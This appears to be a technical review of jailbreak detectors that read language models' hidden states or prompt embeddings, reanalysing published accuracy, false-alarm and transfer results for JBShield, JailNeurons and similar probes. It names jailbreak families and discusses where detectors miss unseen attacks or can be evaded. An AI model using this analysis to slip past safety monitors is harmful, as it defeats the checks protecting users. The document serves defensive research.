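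Requiring both signals reduces false alarms. If the harm check fires on 10% of harmless prompts, the two checks together fire on at most 10%, even if the jailbreak check fires on all of them. Zhang and colleagues measured false alarms on prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. JBShield's average false-positive rate was 2%, with 6% on Mistral, 4% on Vicuna 7B and zero on the other three models. Doda's harm probes raised false alarms far more often on XSTest. The datasets and models differ, but the jailbreak check would naturally keep most prompts that sound dangerous but have no jailbreak wrapper from being flagged.

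### Detection when the attack is known

For the main test, Zhang and colleagues ran nine attacks on five models, using 850 harmless prompts from Alpaca and 850 harmful requests from AdvBench and HEx-PHI. They calibrated JBShield separately for each attack and model with 30 harmless prompts, 30 harmful requests and 30 jailbreaks made by that attack, then tested it on other prompts from the same sources. This is the easiest grade of "unseen", because only the prompts were new. The table gives the accuracy figures.

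| Attack | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks shared by users | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| GCG | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| SAA | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| AutoDAN | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| PAIR | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| DrAttack | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Puzzler | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
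| Zulu | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Base64 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

The mean accuracy was 0.95 and the mean F1 was 0.94. A simpler method, which compared a prompt's hidden state directly with the averages for harmless and harmful prompts, had a mean F1 of 0.62. Its F1 was zero on GCG for three of the five models, but between 0.92 and 1.00 on Zulu and Base64. Zulu and Base64 prompts evidently differ so much from ordinary English requests that even this simple comparison can detect them.

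"Accuracy" in these results probably means recall. The researchers say that each test uses equal numbers of jailbreak and harmless prompts. A detector that never fires would then be right half of the time, yet several of the baseline detectors in the same comparison have an accuracy of 0.00. Recall explains this, as a detector that never fires catches no attacks. It also explains the result for an early version of Llama Guard on jailbreaks shared by users, tested with Mistral: an accuracy of 0.68 and an F1 of 0.81. With recall R and no false alarms,

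F1 = 2R / (1 + R) = 1.36 / 1.68 = 0.81

JBShield's own result for PAIR on Llama 3, an accuracy of 0.77 and an F1 of 0.86, fits the same reading, because an ordinary accuracy of 0.77 on a balanced test can't give an F1 above about 0.82.

The "accuracy" reported for JBShield seems to be recall, but that is an inference, and one result conflicts with it. With only 10 calibration prompts of each kind, JBShield had an accuracy of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.18 on PAIR attacks against Mistral. A recall of 0.55 on a balanced test can't produce an F1 that low. Ordinary accuracy would explain both figures if the detector caught 10% of the attacks and raised no false alarms, so the researchers may not have calculated every figure in the same way.

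Whether "accuracy" means recall or ordinary accuracy, the results for Mistral imply many false alarms on everyday instructions. If it means recall, the version calibrated on DrAttack (0.82, with an F1 of 0.80) flagged about 23% of harmless Alpaca prompts. If it means ordinary accuracy, the version calibrated on users' jailbreaks (0.84, with an F1 of 0.86) flagged about 30%. These false alarm rates are not apparent from the averages of 0.95 and 0.94.

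The researchers chose 30 calibration prompts of each kind after trying between 10 and 50 on Mistral. The score on PAIR rose from 0.55 with 10 prompts to 0.84 with 30, then fell to 0.79 with 50. Between 10 and 50 prompts, the score on users' jailbreaks fell from 0.90 to 0.81, and on DrAttack from 0.87 to 0.78. The researchers attribute these declines to overfitting, although more data usually reduces overfitting. A single direction may fit a varied set of prompts less well than a small, uniform set, or the differences may partly be chance, because each calibration set is a random sample. Mistral's results with 30 prompts are identical to its results in the main test, so for that model the researchers chose the setting using the same scores they later reported.

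The main test measures detection of jailbreak attempts, whether or not they work. In a smaller test, the researchers collected 100 jailbreaks written by users that had succeeded on all five models, then calibrated on 30 and tested on the other 70. Accuracy was between 0.79 and 0.88. The successful attacks were much harder to detect on Vicuna 13B, where accuracy was 0.79, compared with 0.99 on users' jailbreaks in the main test.

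### The transfer test

Zhang and colleagues also calibrated JBShield on one attack and tested it on another, using only Mistral 7B. The toxic concept and its threshold come from plain harmful requests and harmless prompts, so changing the calibration attack affects only the jailbreak check. The experiment therefore tests how well v_j, its layer and T_j work on an attack that was not used to calibrate them.

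In most combinations, accuracy was above 0.84 and F1 above 0.86. On AutoDAN, Zulu and Base64, both were above 0.90 whichever attack supplied the calibration data. This is surprising given the word lists, since it isn't obvious why a direction that corresponds to "decode" would detect a persona prompt. The directions may share a component that the top words don't show, such as a general shift away from how the model represents plain harmful requests. Measuring the cosine similarity between the nine directions would be a simple way to check.

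Puzzler was the exception, with accuracy around 0.75 but F1 below 0.2. These two numbers can't both come from a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts. If 0.75 is recall, F1 would be at least about 0.55, even if the detector flagged every harmless prompt. If 0.75 is ordinary accuracy, F1 would be at least about 0.67.

The likely explanation is that the Puzzler test contained far more harmless prompts than attacks. In the appendix that accompanies the code, Zhang and colleagues list 850 prompts for most attacks, 520 for DrAttack and only 50 for Puzzler. They also warn that results may vary because of these differences in size and because they choose calibration prompts at random. Suppose that the test contained 20 Puzzler prompts, the number left after setting 30 aside for calibration, and 820 harmless ones. If the detector caught 15 of the 20 and flagged 123 harmless prompts,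 or 15%, then

F1 = (2 × 15) / (2 × 15 + 5 + 123) = 0.19

With 820 attacks instead of 20, the same recall and false-positive rate would give an F1 of 0.79. Puzzler's F1 could therefore fall below 0.2 even if the detector were no worse than it is on a balanced test. If the test included all 50 Puzzler prompts, an F1 that low would require a higher false-positive rate, about 35% or more.

The same explanation fits a result from the main test. On Vicuna 13B, Puzzler had an accuracy of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.75. Catching all 20 attacks and flagging 13 of 820 harmless prompts would give those scores. This is an inference, and some details don't match it. On Llama 2, the accuracy for Puzzler was 0.81, which can't be the recall of a single run on 20 prompts. The calibration experiment also includes a Puzzler result with 50 calibration prompts, which would leave no Puzzler prompts for testing.

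The researchers suggest instead that Puzzler activates the toxic concept with a different strength from other jailbreaks, which causes more false positives. This can't be the whole explanation, because false positives come from harmless prompts. A detector calibrated on GCG flags the same harmless prompts whether the researchers test it on Puzzler or AutoDAN, because its thresholds stay the same. Weaker activation of the toxic concept could lower recall on Puzzler. If 0.75 is the recall, JBShield misses about a quarter of Puzzler prompts, a moderate loss compared with the other attacks.

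### Harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers

All the harmless prompts in the transfer test were plain Alpaca instructions, so a detector that flagged any jailbreak wrapper would do well. Zhang and colleagues tested for this in a separate experiment by replacing the harmful content in 850 AutoDAN prompts with harmless content. JBShield should let these prompts through, because they contain a jailbreak but no harm. The table compares the share of them it flagged with the share of real AutoDAN attacks it caught in the main test.

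| Model | AutoDAN attacks caught (%) | Harmless requests in AutoDAN wrappers flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 81 |
| Vicuna 7B | 97 | 9 |
| Vicuna 13B | 99 | 81 |
| Llama 2 7B | 98 | 3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 97 | 7 |

On the Llama models and Vicuna 7B, JBShield let through between 91% and 97% of the harmless requests while catching nearly all the attacks. The harmless requests and the attacks had the same kind of wrapper, so on these models the detector is clearly responding to the request. This control makes the experiment one of the better pieces of evidence that a hidden-state trigger can tell a harmful request from a harmless one inside a jailbreak.

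On Mistral and Vicuna 13B, JBShield let through only 19% of AutoDAN prompts with harmless requests inside, so most of the AutoDAN prompts it caught on these models would have triggered it even without a harmful request. The harm check must be responsible, because it should have kept JBShield from flagging the harmless versions. The model may represent the wrapper itself as harmful, since persona templates often describe characters who ignore rules. The threshold may also be too low for wrapped prompts, because JBShield sets it using only plain harmful requests and Alpaca instructions. Neither explanation accounts for the large difference between Vicuna 7B and Vicuna 13B, two versions of the same model.

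The only transfer test therefore used Mistral, one of the two models on which the harm check barely distinguishes wrapped harmless requests from wrapped harmful ones. The results may show that the jailbreak concept generalizes between attacks, or that both checks fire on most prompts that look unlike Alpaca instructions and plain harmful requests. Zulu and Base64, two of the three attacks with the best transfer, are the ones that even the crude comparison with average hidden states detected easily.

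Two experiments could separate these explanations. The first would repeat the transfer test on Llama 3, where the harm check works on AutoDAN wrappers. If a detector calibrated on GCG still caught AutoDAN there and let wrapped harmless requests through, the jailbreak concept would have to contain something both attacks share. The second would stay with Mistral and use harmless requests wrapped by each of the nine attacks as negative examples. The existing wrapped-request test covers only AutoDAN, so the false-positive rate on harmless prompts in Zulu or Base64 is unknown for all five models.

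*Hiding in Plain Text*, from another research group, tests JBShield on a harder benchmark called GoalFrameBench. It contains harmful and harmless requests framed in similar ways, such as a film script or a researcher's question. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the prompts, often by keeping a harmful prompt's framing and replacing its goal with a harmless one. Across eight models, JBShield's accuracy ranged from 0.59 to 0.75 and its F1 from 0.62 to 0.76. The best accuracy was on Llama 3 8B, so letting harmless AutoDAN prompts through doesn't guarantee good results on other wrappers.

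*Hiding in Plain Text* also proposes a rival detector, FrameShield, part of which was trained on GoalFrameBench. The comparison is therefore biased against JBShield. JBShield's own low scores are more informative, but they combine missed attacks with false alarms, so they don't show which problem is larger.

### Calibrating without knowing the attack

Derya and Sunar object that JBShield chooses the jailbreak layer separately for each attack, so the defender must know the attack family when the prompt arrives. JBShield also sets the direction v_j and the threshold T_j per attack. Its mean accuracy of 0.95 comes from tests where the detector was always calibrated on the attack being tested, which a real defender couldn't arrange. The transfer test is closer to real use, but it covers only one model. Derya and Sunar also found that an attack optimized against the detector could evade it on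 Llama 3 8B.

A developer could run all nine versions of the jailbreak check and flag a prompt if any of them fires and the harm check fires too. This would raise recall on a new attack family, because a new attack would need to resemble only one of the nine known ones. The harm check would limit the extra false alarms, since all nine versions share it. On Mistral, though, it would prevent few false alarms on harmless requests in AutoDAN wrappers, because it fires on about four in five of them.

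Another option is to calibrate once on a mixture of attacks, in line with the researchers' suggestion of adding more varied calibration prompts. The rank-1 decomposition makes this harder than it sounds. Suppose that half of the jailbreak prompts move the hidden state 3 units along one direction, u, and the other half move it 2 units along another direction, z, at right angles to u. Then, for N pairs,

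Σ (d_i · v)² = (N/2) [9 (u · v)² + 4 (z · v)²]

The sum is largest when v = u. The attacks that move the hidden state along z then have zero cosine similarity with the jailbreak concept, even though they made up half of the calibration data. Keeping two or more singular vectors would preserve both directions but would also let the check respond to more kinds of difference, including harmless ones.

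JBShield's small calibration set is most useful after someone discovers a new attack. With about 30 examples of that attack, a developer can add a version of the jailbreak check for it without retraining the model. Until then, detection depends on how closely the new attack resembles the old ones.

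## Probes tested on attack methods left out of training

JBShield needs examples of each attack, but developers can't know what the next attack will be. They could instead train one probe on every available jailbreak and hope that it learns what the jailbreaks have in common. This works only if jailbreaks share a feature that other prompts lack, and researchers disagree on whether they do. One way to find out is to train a probe on many attack methods and test it on methods left out of training.

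### Thirty-five attack methods on five models

Kirch and colleagues applied 35 attack methods to 300 requests and included a plain version of each request, for a total of 10,800 prompts. The methods included personas, fake dialogues placed before the request, Base64 and other encodings, and instructions that restrict the form of the answer, such as replying only in JSON (a structured data format). The researchers ran the prompts on Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Ministral 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and used HarmBench's grader to classify each answer as harmful or not.

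The probes had to predict that decision from the hidden state of the prompt's last token, before the model had written anything. Kirch and colleagues compared a linear probe with two that can also detect non-linear patterns in the hidden state. One was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with a single hidden layer of eight units. The other was a two-layer transformer that first turns the hidden state into a sequence of eight vectors. If success were encoded non-linearly, the MLP and the transformer should do better than the linear probe.

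For the test on known methods, the researchers balanced the data so that half of the prompts were successful attacks. For the held-out test, they took the most successful attacks on each model and trained a separate probe for each, with that attack left out of the training data. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the attacks for the held-out test.

| Model | Linear, known | Linear, held out | Transformer, known | Transformer, held out | MLP, known | MLP, held out |
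|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 77 | 47 | 70 | 61 | 75 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87 | 62 | 88 | 56 | 86 | 55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83 | 64 | 81 | 62 | 81 | 55 |
| Ministral 8B | 89 | 79 | 88 | 76 | 87 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81 | 41 | 79 | 48 | 81 | 51 |

Every probe was at least 70% accurate on the attack methods it was trained on, but average accuracy on held-out methods was below 65% for every model except Ministral, and three of the averages were below 50%. The non-linear probes transferred no better than the linear one, so a more flexible classifier doesn't solve the problem.

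The probes did fairly well on some new attacks and were of no use on others, so the averages describe few of the attacks. Kirch and colleagues describe ten held-out attacks per model but plot eleven groups, which they identify only by number. Across three probes and five models, that makes 165 results, of which 41 are above 80%, including 15 on Ministral. On Llama 3.1, the linear probe averaged 62% and was above 80% on four groups, so it averaged at most 52% on the other seven. On Gemma, it was above 80% on two groups and averaged at most 40% on the other nine.

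Each group has at least 300 prompts, so the standard error of each accuracy figure is at most about three points, and differences this large can't be due to chance.

The test should also have been easier than one on a truly new attack, since the probes had seen the same requests in other wrappers. Many of the 35 methods are also close variants of one another, including four versions of the Base64 attack, two of prefix injection (asking the model to begin its answer with set words) and two that imitate a Wikipedia article. When one version is held out, the others stay in training, so the held-out method often belongs to a family the probes have already seen. GCG and AutoDAN appear only in the results for Gemma, so the study also provides little evidence about optimized suffixes.

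### How accuracy can fall below chance

A probe that has learned nothing useful should be right about half the time on a balanced test. An accuracy of 41% is lower than that mostly because the probes predict whether an attack succeeds, and attack methods differ greatly in how often they succeed.

Llama 3.1 answered 8% of all the prompts harmfully, or about 861 of them. If the researchers balanced the data by keeping every success and an equal number of randomly chosen failures, they would have kept about one in 11.5 of the 9,939 failures. The most successful method on this model, a persona prompt, worked on 40% of requests, so it would contribute 120 successes and about 16 failures. A method with the median success rate of 4% would contribute 12 successes and about 25 failures. Successes would then make up 88% of the persona prompts in the training data, compared with 32% of the median method's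 prompts. A probe can do well on such data by recognizing the method and predicting its usual result.

That approach fails on a new method, because the probe has no record of how often the method works. It will probably treat the new prompts like those of whichever known method they resemble. Let p be the new method's success rate and q the share of its prompts that the probe expects to succeed. If the probe can't tell the method's successes from its failures, its accuracy is

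accuracy = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

| Success rate of the new method (p) | Share the probe expects to succeed (q) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 90% | 21% |
| 14% | 10% | 79% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |
| 90% | 10% | 18% |
| 50% | any | 50% |

The probe is equally uninformative in every row, yet its accuracy ranges from 18% to 82%. Its accuracy is certain to be 50% only when the test set has equal numbers of successes and failures. In the published study, the held-out groups have 300 prompts each, except for one with 600. Since 300 is the full number of requests per method, the researchers apparently didn't balance the groups.

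If so, 50% is the wrong baseline for these results. No attack method succeeded on more than 14% of requests with Llama 3.2, so a rule that always predicts failure would be right at least 86% of the time on any held-out attack. The probes averaged between 55% and 64%. On Gemma, where the best attack method reached 35%, the same rule would be right at least 65% of the time, and the probes averaged between 47% and 61%.

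The same arithmetic may explain the good results on Ministral. Kirch and colleagues note that this model has had no safety fine-tuning. Several attacks work on most requests to it, and one persona prompt works on more than 90%. A probe that predicts success for strong-looking attacks would be right on most held-out attacks without having learned any feature the attacks share.

Kirch and colleagues did balance the held-out test sets in an earlier version of the study, which covered Gemma alone. The probes were only a limited improvement over guessing on average, and they did worse than guessing on some attacks. Differences in success rate can't explain results worse than guessing on a balanced set. Chance may explain some of them, because balancing makes the sets small. GCG worked on 10% of requests, so its balanced set has about 30 successes and 30 failures, which gives a standard error of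 more than six points. If chance isn't the explanation, the probe must have ranked some attacks' failures above their successes. This might happen if a cue that marks success for most methods marks failure for the new one.

The two versions also differ on which attacks work. In the earlier one, a prompt with five fake dialogues succeeded on 83% of requests to Gemma, and a persona prompt succeeded on 66%. In the published one, no method exceeds 35% on the same model. A probe's labels can evidently change a lot with the set-up, even when the model, the requests and the grader stay the same.

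Jailbreak success also depends on the request. On Llama 3.2, only a few attack methods succeeded more often than the plain requests, so many of the "successful jailbreaks" may be requests the model would have answered anyway. A probe could predict these by recognizing mild requests from its training data.

The success label has another drawback for a trigger. All 10,800 prompts ask for something harmful, so a trigger built on such a probe, like JBShield's jailbreak check, could fire on much ordinary traffic unless it were paired with a harm check.

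### The dispute over a common jailbreak feature

The case for a common feature goes back to Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. For each jailbreak prompt, they subtracted the hidden state of the plain request from that of the wrapped one:

Δ = h(wrapped request) − h(plain request)

Averaging Δ over the prompts of one attack type gives that type's jailbreak vector. The vectors of different types resembled one another, and steering with one type's vector could make other types less effective. This suggested that different jailbreaks work on the model in a similar way. Kirch and colleagues say that such vectors give limited control over the model's behaviour. They conclude from their own transfer results that jailbreaks exploit distinct features, but add that a universal feature may exist that their probes were too simple to find.

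Their evidence for distinct features includes a two-dimensional plot of the Δ vectors in which the prompts cluster by attack method. Ball and colleagues found the same clustering. The clusters aren't evidence against a common feature, because the plotting method, t-SNE, uses only the distances between points. A component present in every Δ shifts all the points by the same amount, which leaves those distances, and therefore the plot, unchanged.

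A simple model shows how both sides could be right. Suppose that attack method k moves the hidden state by

v_k = c + u_k

where c is the same for every method and u_k is particular to method k. Let c have length 3 and each u_k length 4, all at right angles to one another. Any two jailbreak vectors then have a cosine similarity of 9/25 = 0.36, a clear resemblance in a space with thousands of dimensions, where unrelated vectors are close to zero.

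In this model, subtracting v₁ from a prompt made with method 2 removes c and leaves u₂ − u₁. If c is the part that stops the model from refusing, steering with v₁ also blocks method 2.

Detection carries over less well. A probe that uses v₁, scaled to length 1, as its direction gives an average score of 5 to prompts from method 1 and 9/5 = 1.8 to prompts from method 2. A threshold that suits method 1 will miss most prompts from method 2.

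Transfer may also depend on whether a probe is trained to detect jailbreak attempts or only successful ones. A feature present in every attempt, successful or not, would help detect attempts but not predict which ones succeed. Nearly all of Kirch and colleagues' prompts are attempts, so such a feature would appear in both their successful and failed examples. Their results are therefore better evidence against a common feature of successful jailbreaks than against a common feature of jailbreak prompts. Transfer on Mistral was much better in JBShield's test, which compared jailbreak prompts with plain harmful requests, but JBShield also flagged most harmless requests in AutoDAN wrappers on that model.

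Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to steer the models, to test whether the probes had found something that influences the answer. They changed the hidden states of 100 plain harmful requests until the probe predicted that the request would fail. On average over the five models, the share of harmful answers fell from 21% to 5% with the MLP probe, 13% with the transformer probe and 15% with the linear probe. Steering in the opposite direction with the MLP probe raised the share to 41%. The researchers chose settings that kept general knowledge scores about the same.

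The MLP probe was the best for steering but no better than the other probes at predicting the outcomes of new attacks. So a probe can find a feature that controls compliance without being able to distinguish an unfamiliar method's successes from its failures. The steered requests had no jailbreak wrapper, so these results don't show how steering works on unseen attacks.

### Why ten methods can count as one

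The same model shows how much the choice of training attacks matters. Suppose u_k still has length 4 but has two parts, one shared by the whole attack family, with squared length 12, and one found only in method k, with squared length 4. The probe's direction is the average of the jailbreak vectors in its training set, scaled to length 1.

Averaging over many methods shrinks the parts they don't share. With ten methods from ten families, the common part c keeps its full length, while the squared length of everything else falls from 16 to 1.6. With ten methods from a single family, all ten also share the family part, so averaging preserves it along with c, and the probe can't separate the two.

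The table is based on the assumptions that scores on other prompts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that attack scores have the same standard deviation, and that the threshold allows 1% false positives.

| Training attacks | Average score, training attacks | Recall, training attacks | Average score, new family | Recall, new family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One method | 5.0 | 100% | 1.8 | 30% |
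| Ten methods from one family | 4.6 | 99% | 1.9 | 35% |
| Ten methods, two from each of five families | 3.4 | 87% | 2.6 | 62% |
| Ten methods from ten families | 3.3 | 82% | 2.8 | 67% |

Training on ten methods from one family raises recall on a new family by only five points over training on a single method, while training on ten methods from ten families more than doubles it. A developer who tested only on known attacks would prefer the single-family training set, because its recall on them is 99%, compared with 82% for the ten-family set. Real probes are more flexible than this one and could do better on the known attacks, but only by using features of those attacks that a new family lacks.

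By this reasoning, the number of attack methods in a training set is a poor measure of its variety. Kirch and colleagues' four versions of Base64, for example, would add little more variety than one.

### JailNeurons: one training set against another

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From “Sure” to “Sorry”*, compared a narrow training set with a varied one in models that accept images. They first trained a linear support vector machine on the hidden states of one layer, using one set of attacks and one set of harmless prompts. It was nearly always right on those two sets. They then tested it on three attack sets and three harmless sets. On Janus-Pro 7B, its accuracy on the worst set was at most 80%, whichever layer they used.

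They suspected that most of the hidden state was noise for this purpose, so they looked for the positions in it that make a jailbreak work, which they call JailNeurons. For each chosen layer, they replace the hidden state h with

h′ = (1 − m) ⊙ h

where m holds one number between 0 and 1 for each position in h. A value of 1 blanks the position and a value of 0 leaves it alone. Starting from jailbreaks that succeed, they search for the m that minimizes

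λ · (sum of the entries of m) + (loss for answering "sorry")

The first term keeps the number of blanked positions low, and the second is small when the model begins its answer with "sorry". Positions where m is above a cutoff are called JailNeurons. With the strength λ that the researchers used, they make up less than 2% of all positions. The detector, JDJN, collects these positions from every third or fifth layer and passes them to a linear support vector machine.

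The researchers used three sets of attacks. FigStep puts harmful text into an image, JAMLLM optimizes an image's pixels, and JailBreakV is a mixed benchmark of FigStep prompts, images related to the request, and text jailbreaks transferred from language models. They trained one detector on JailBreakV and another on FigStep, both with MM-Vet as the harmless set. All the test attacks had succeeded against the model. The table gives recall in percent at a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

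| Model | Training attacks | JailBreakV | FigStep | JAMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | JailBreakV | 99.7 | 100 | 94.2 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | FigStep | 73.2 | 100 | 52.4 |
| Janus-Pro 7B | JailBreakV | 99.6 | 100 | 85.3 |
| Janus-Pro 7B | FigStep | 83.8 | 100 | 77.6 |

JAMLLM is the only attack family that was new to both detectors. The detector trained on JailBreakV had FigStep prompts in its training data, so its perfect score on FigStep is for a method it was trained on. HiddenDetect, which needs no training on attacks, caught 34% of JAMLLM attacks on LLaVA and 61% on Janus-Pro.

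Training on the mixed benchmark instead of FigStep alone raised recall on JAMLLM by 42 points for LLaVA and 8 for Janus-Pro. Shared topics don't explain the gain, because FigStep and JAMLLM both took their harmful content from AdvBench, yet the detector trained on FigStep did worse. However, the comparison involves only two training sets, which differ in wording and images as well as variety.

Gan and colleagues located JailNeurons separately for each attack set, and the overlap between them shows the same pattern. Of the JailNeurons found for JAMLLM, 48% on LLaVA and 43% on Janus-Pro were also found for JailBreakV, but only 12% and 16% were also found for FigStep. If the sets of neurons were unrelated, the overlap would be about 2%.

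They then tested whether the shared positions affect refusal in LLaVA. When they blanked random positions, the probability that the model answered "sorry" to a successful JAMLLM attack was at most 0.001. Blanking the positions common to JAMLLM and JailBreakV raised it to between 0.31 and 0.42, depending on the layer, and blanking the positions found only with JailBreakV raised it to between 0.18 and 0.30. Blanking the JAMLLM-only positions had a weaker effect on JailBreakV attacks, raising the probability to at most 0.11.

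This supports a view between the two sides of the dispute, that there is a shared core but a large part depends on the attack. But the search for m rewards any position whose removal makes the model say "sorry". Running the same test on harmless prompts would show whether removing these positions makes the model apologize only for jailbreaks or for any prompt.

Selecting JailNeurons mainly reduced false alarms. A version that used all positions from the same layers caught 87% of JAMLLM attacks on LLaVA, but it flagged 44% of ordinary text prompts, compared with 2% for JDJN. Replacing the linear classifier with a more flexible MLP lowered recall on JAMLLM from 94% to 88% on LLaVA but raised it from 85% to 89% on Janus-Pro.

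The transfer results may be somewhat optimistic, because the detector's settings depend on data from the held-out attack. Gan and colleagues report worst-case accuracy over all six test sets, including JAMLLM, for a range of cutoffs, and they recommend the cutoffs that do best on this measure, 0.4 for LLaVA and 0.2 for Janus-Pro. On Janus-Pro, recall on JAMLLM is 85% at a cutoff of 0.2 but 62% at 0.4, and a developer who had never seen the attack wouldn't know which to choose.

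The harmless training set needs variety too. The table gives false-positive rates in percent on LLaVA for detectors that all used JailBreakV as their attack set. MM-Vet has open-ended questions about images, MM-Bench has multiple-choice questions about images, and the text prompts have no image. AndroidControl contains tasks for agents that operate a phone.

| Harmless training set | MM-Vet | MM-Bench | Text prompts | AndroidControl |
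|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| MM-Bench | 16.8 | 0.0 | 34.6 | 21.2 |
| Text prompts | 28.5 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 27.2 |

On MiniGPT-4, the detector trained with MM-Bench flagged 87% of the text prompts. Gan and colleagues suggest that these detectors learned cues such as the presence of an image or a restricted answer format. Training with MM-Vet happened to avoid this, although JDJN's false-positive rate was still higher on XSTest and OR-Bench.

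### Contrastive prototypes: twelve transfers between datasets

A detector can also generalize by comparing a new prompt with typical examples. Qiu and Li (2026) built such a detector, JDPI, in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*. JDPI uses the output of a separate sentence encoder, a small model that turns a text into one vector, rather than the hidden states of the model it protects. It is therefore not a hidden-state trigger, but it also has to detect attack types it was not trained on.

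Qiu and Li first fine-tune the encoder on pairs of prompts so that two harmful prompts, or two harmless ones, get similar vectors, and a mixed pair gets dissimilar ones. They then sort the harmful prompts into between 4 and 12 clusters, do the same with the harmless ones, and keep the centre of each cluster as a prototype. For a new prompt, d_h is the cosine distance to the nearest harmful prototype and d_b the distance to the nearest harmless one. The score is

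s = exp(−d_h/T) / [exp(−d_h/T) + exp(−d_b/T)]

where T is a constant. JDPI flags the prompt if s is at least τ, which is the same as requiring

d_b − d_h ≥ T ln[τ / (1 − τ)]

The prompt must be closer to a harmful prototype than to a harmless one by a fixed margin. Qiu and Li choose that margin on the training dataset and keep it when they test on another dataset.

They used four datasets. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak contain harmful and harmless prompts, both plain and wrapped. BeaverTailsQA contains questions with their answers, and TomGibbs contains attacks that use word-substitution ciphers. Every example is labelled harmful or harmless, regardless of whether the prompt is a jailbreak. The table compares JDPI with an ordinary linear classifier on the same encoder for all twelve combinations. The figures are rounded percentages, some calculated from the reported accuracies and averages.

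| Trained on | Tested on | JDPI: harmful missed | JDPI: harmless flagged | Classifier: harmful missed | Classifier: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | WildJailbreak | 12 | 4 | 11 | 4 |
| WildGuardMix | BeaverTailsQA | 22 | 43 | 20 | 46 |
| WildGuardMix | TomGibbs | 11 | 42 | 11 | 41 |
| WildJailbreak | WildGuardMix | 6 | 13 | 6 | 13 |
| WildJailbreak | BeaverTailsQA | 35 | 44 | 37 | 47 |
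| WildJailbreak | TomGibbs | 18 | 41 | 15 | 48 |
| BeaverTailsQA | WildGuardMix | 39 | 13 | 28 | 23 |
| BeaverTailsQA | WildJailbreak | 58 | 13 | 44 | 18 |
| BeaverTailsQA | TomGibbs | 10 | 64 | 5 | 83 |
| TomGibbs | WildGuardMix | 32 | 35 | 8 | 82 |
| TomGibbs | WildJailbreak | 38 | 40 | 11 | 72 |
| TomGibbs | BeaverTailsQA | 32 | 42 | 3 | 91 |

The two good results are between WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, which share some prompt texts. Across the other ten combinations, JDPI averages 68% accuracy and the classifier 66%. On the datasets it was trained on, JDPI missed 5% to 23% of harmful examples and flagged 5% to 15% of harmless ones.

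JDPI's higher average accuracy comes mostly from the two detectors' different thresholds, though Qiu and Li present it as greater robustness to a change of dataset. Over all twelve combinations, JDPI flags 33% of harmless examples and misses 26% of harmful ones, while the classifier flags 47% and misses 17%. Their AUROCs are almost the same, at 0.769 for JDPI and 0.764 for the classifier.

These tests all use new datasets, but none leaves out an attack method or family by design. The transfer to TomGibbs comes closest to testing a new family, because that dataset includes ciphers. After training on WildGuardMix, JDPI caught 89% of the harmful TomGibbs examples but also flagged 42% of the harmless ones. About half of the harmless examples use harmful vocabulary in a request with a harmless purpose, so the detector may be reacting to the words. In the transfer to BeaverTailsQA, the labels depend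 on the answer as well as the question. A dangerous question with a safe answer therefore counts as harmless, and a detector that has learned to classify prompts will flag many such pairs.

A threshold can fail even when the dataset stays the same. Qiu and Li set the thresholds for TomGibbs on complete prompts, then replayed the same kind of attack as a conversation. They scored the conversation after every user message and counted it as flagged if any score passed the threshold. The classifier flagged every conversation, including the harmless ones. JDPI flagged 22% of the harmless conversations when it scored all the user's messages so far, and 51% when it scored only the latest one. Each extra message is another chance for a false alarm, so a threshold that suits one prompt may be too low for a long conversation.

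## Reading more tokens, more layers or a prompted answer

Most of the detectors described so far read a single hidden state, at one layer and one token. Doda's probes of this kind missed up to 36% of harmful requests inside jailbreak templates. A designer can keep the same training data and concept but have the probe read many tokens, many layers, or the hidden state after an added question.

### A short harmful passage in a long prompt

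The simplest way to use every token is to score each one and take the average:

s = (1/n) Σ w · h_j

Here h_j is the hidden state of token j, and n is the number of tokens. In a long prompt, harmless tokens can dilute the signal from the harmful ones until it disappears.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, measured how serious this problem is. They built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. They trained the probes on 3,175 examples, none of them long, and tested them on prompts padded with code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Each long attack contained a single harmful request, placed at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. The averaging probe missed 13.7% of short attacks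 and 99.1% of long ones.

An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one. A small neural network first turns each hidden state into a shorter vector y_j. The score is then

s = Σ_h [Σ_j exp(q_h · y_j) (v_h · y_j) / Σ_j exp(q_h · y_j)]

The outer sum runs over several heads, each with a learned vector q_h that sets a token's weight and a vector v_h that sets its score. Harmful tokens can get thousands of times more weight than harmless ones, but the denominator still adds up the weights of all tokens.

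The MultiMax probe takes each head's highest-scoring token and ignores the rest:

s = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j)

Kramár and colleagues' preferred design, which they call the max of rolling means, is a compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest:

s = max_t [Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j], with both sums over the ten tokens that end at t

Here α_j is a token's attention weight and v_j its score.

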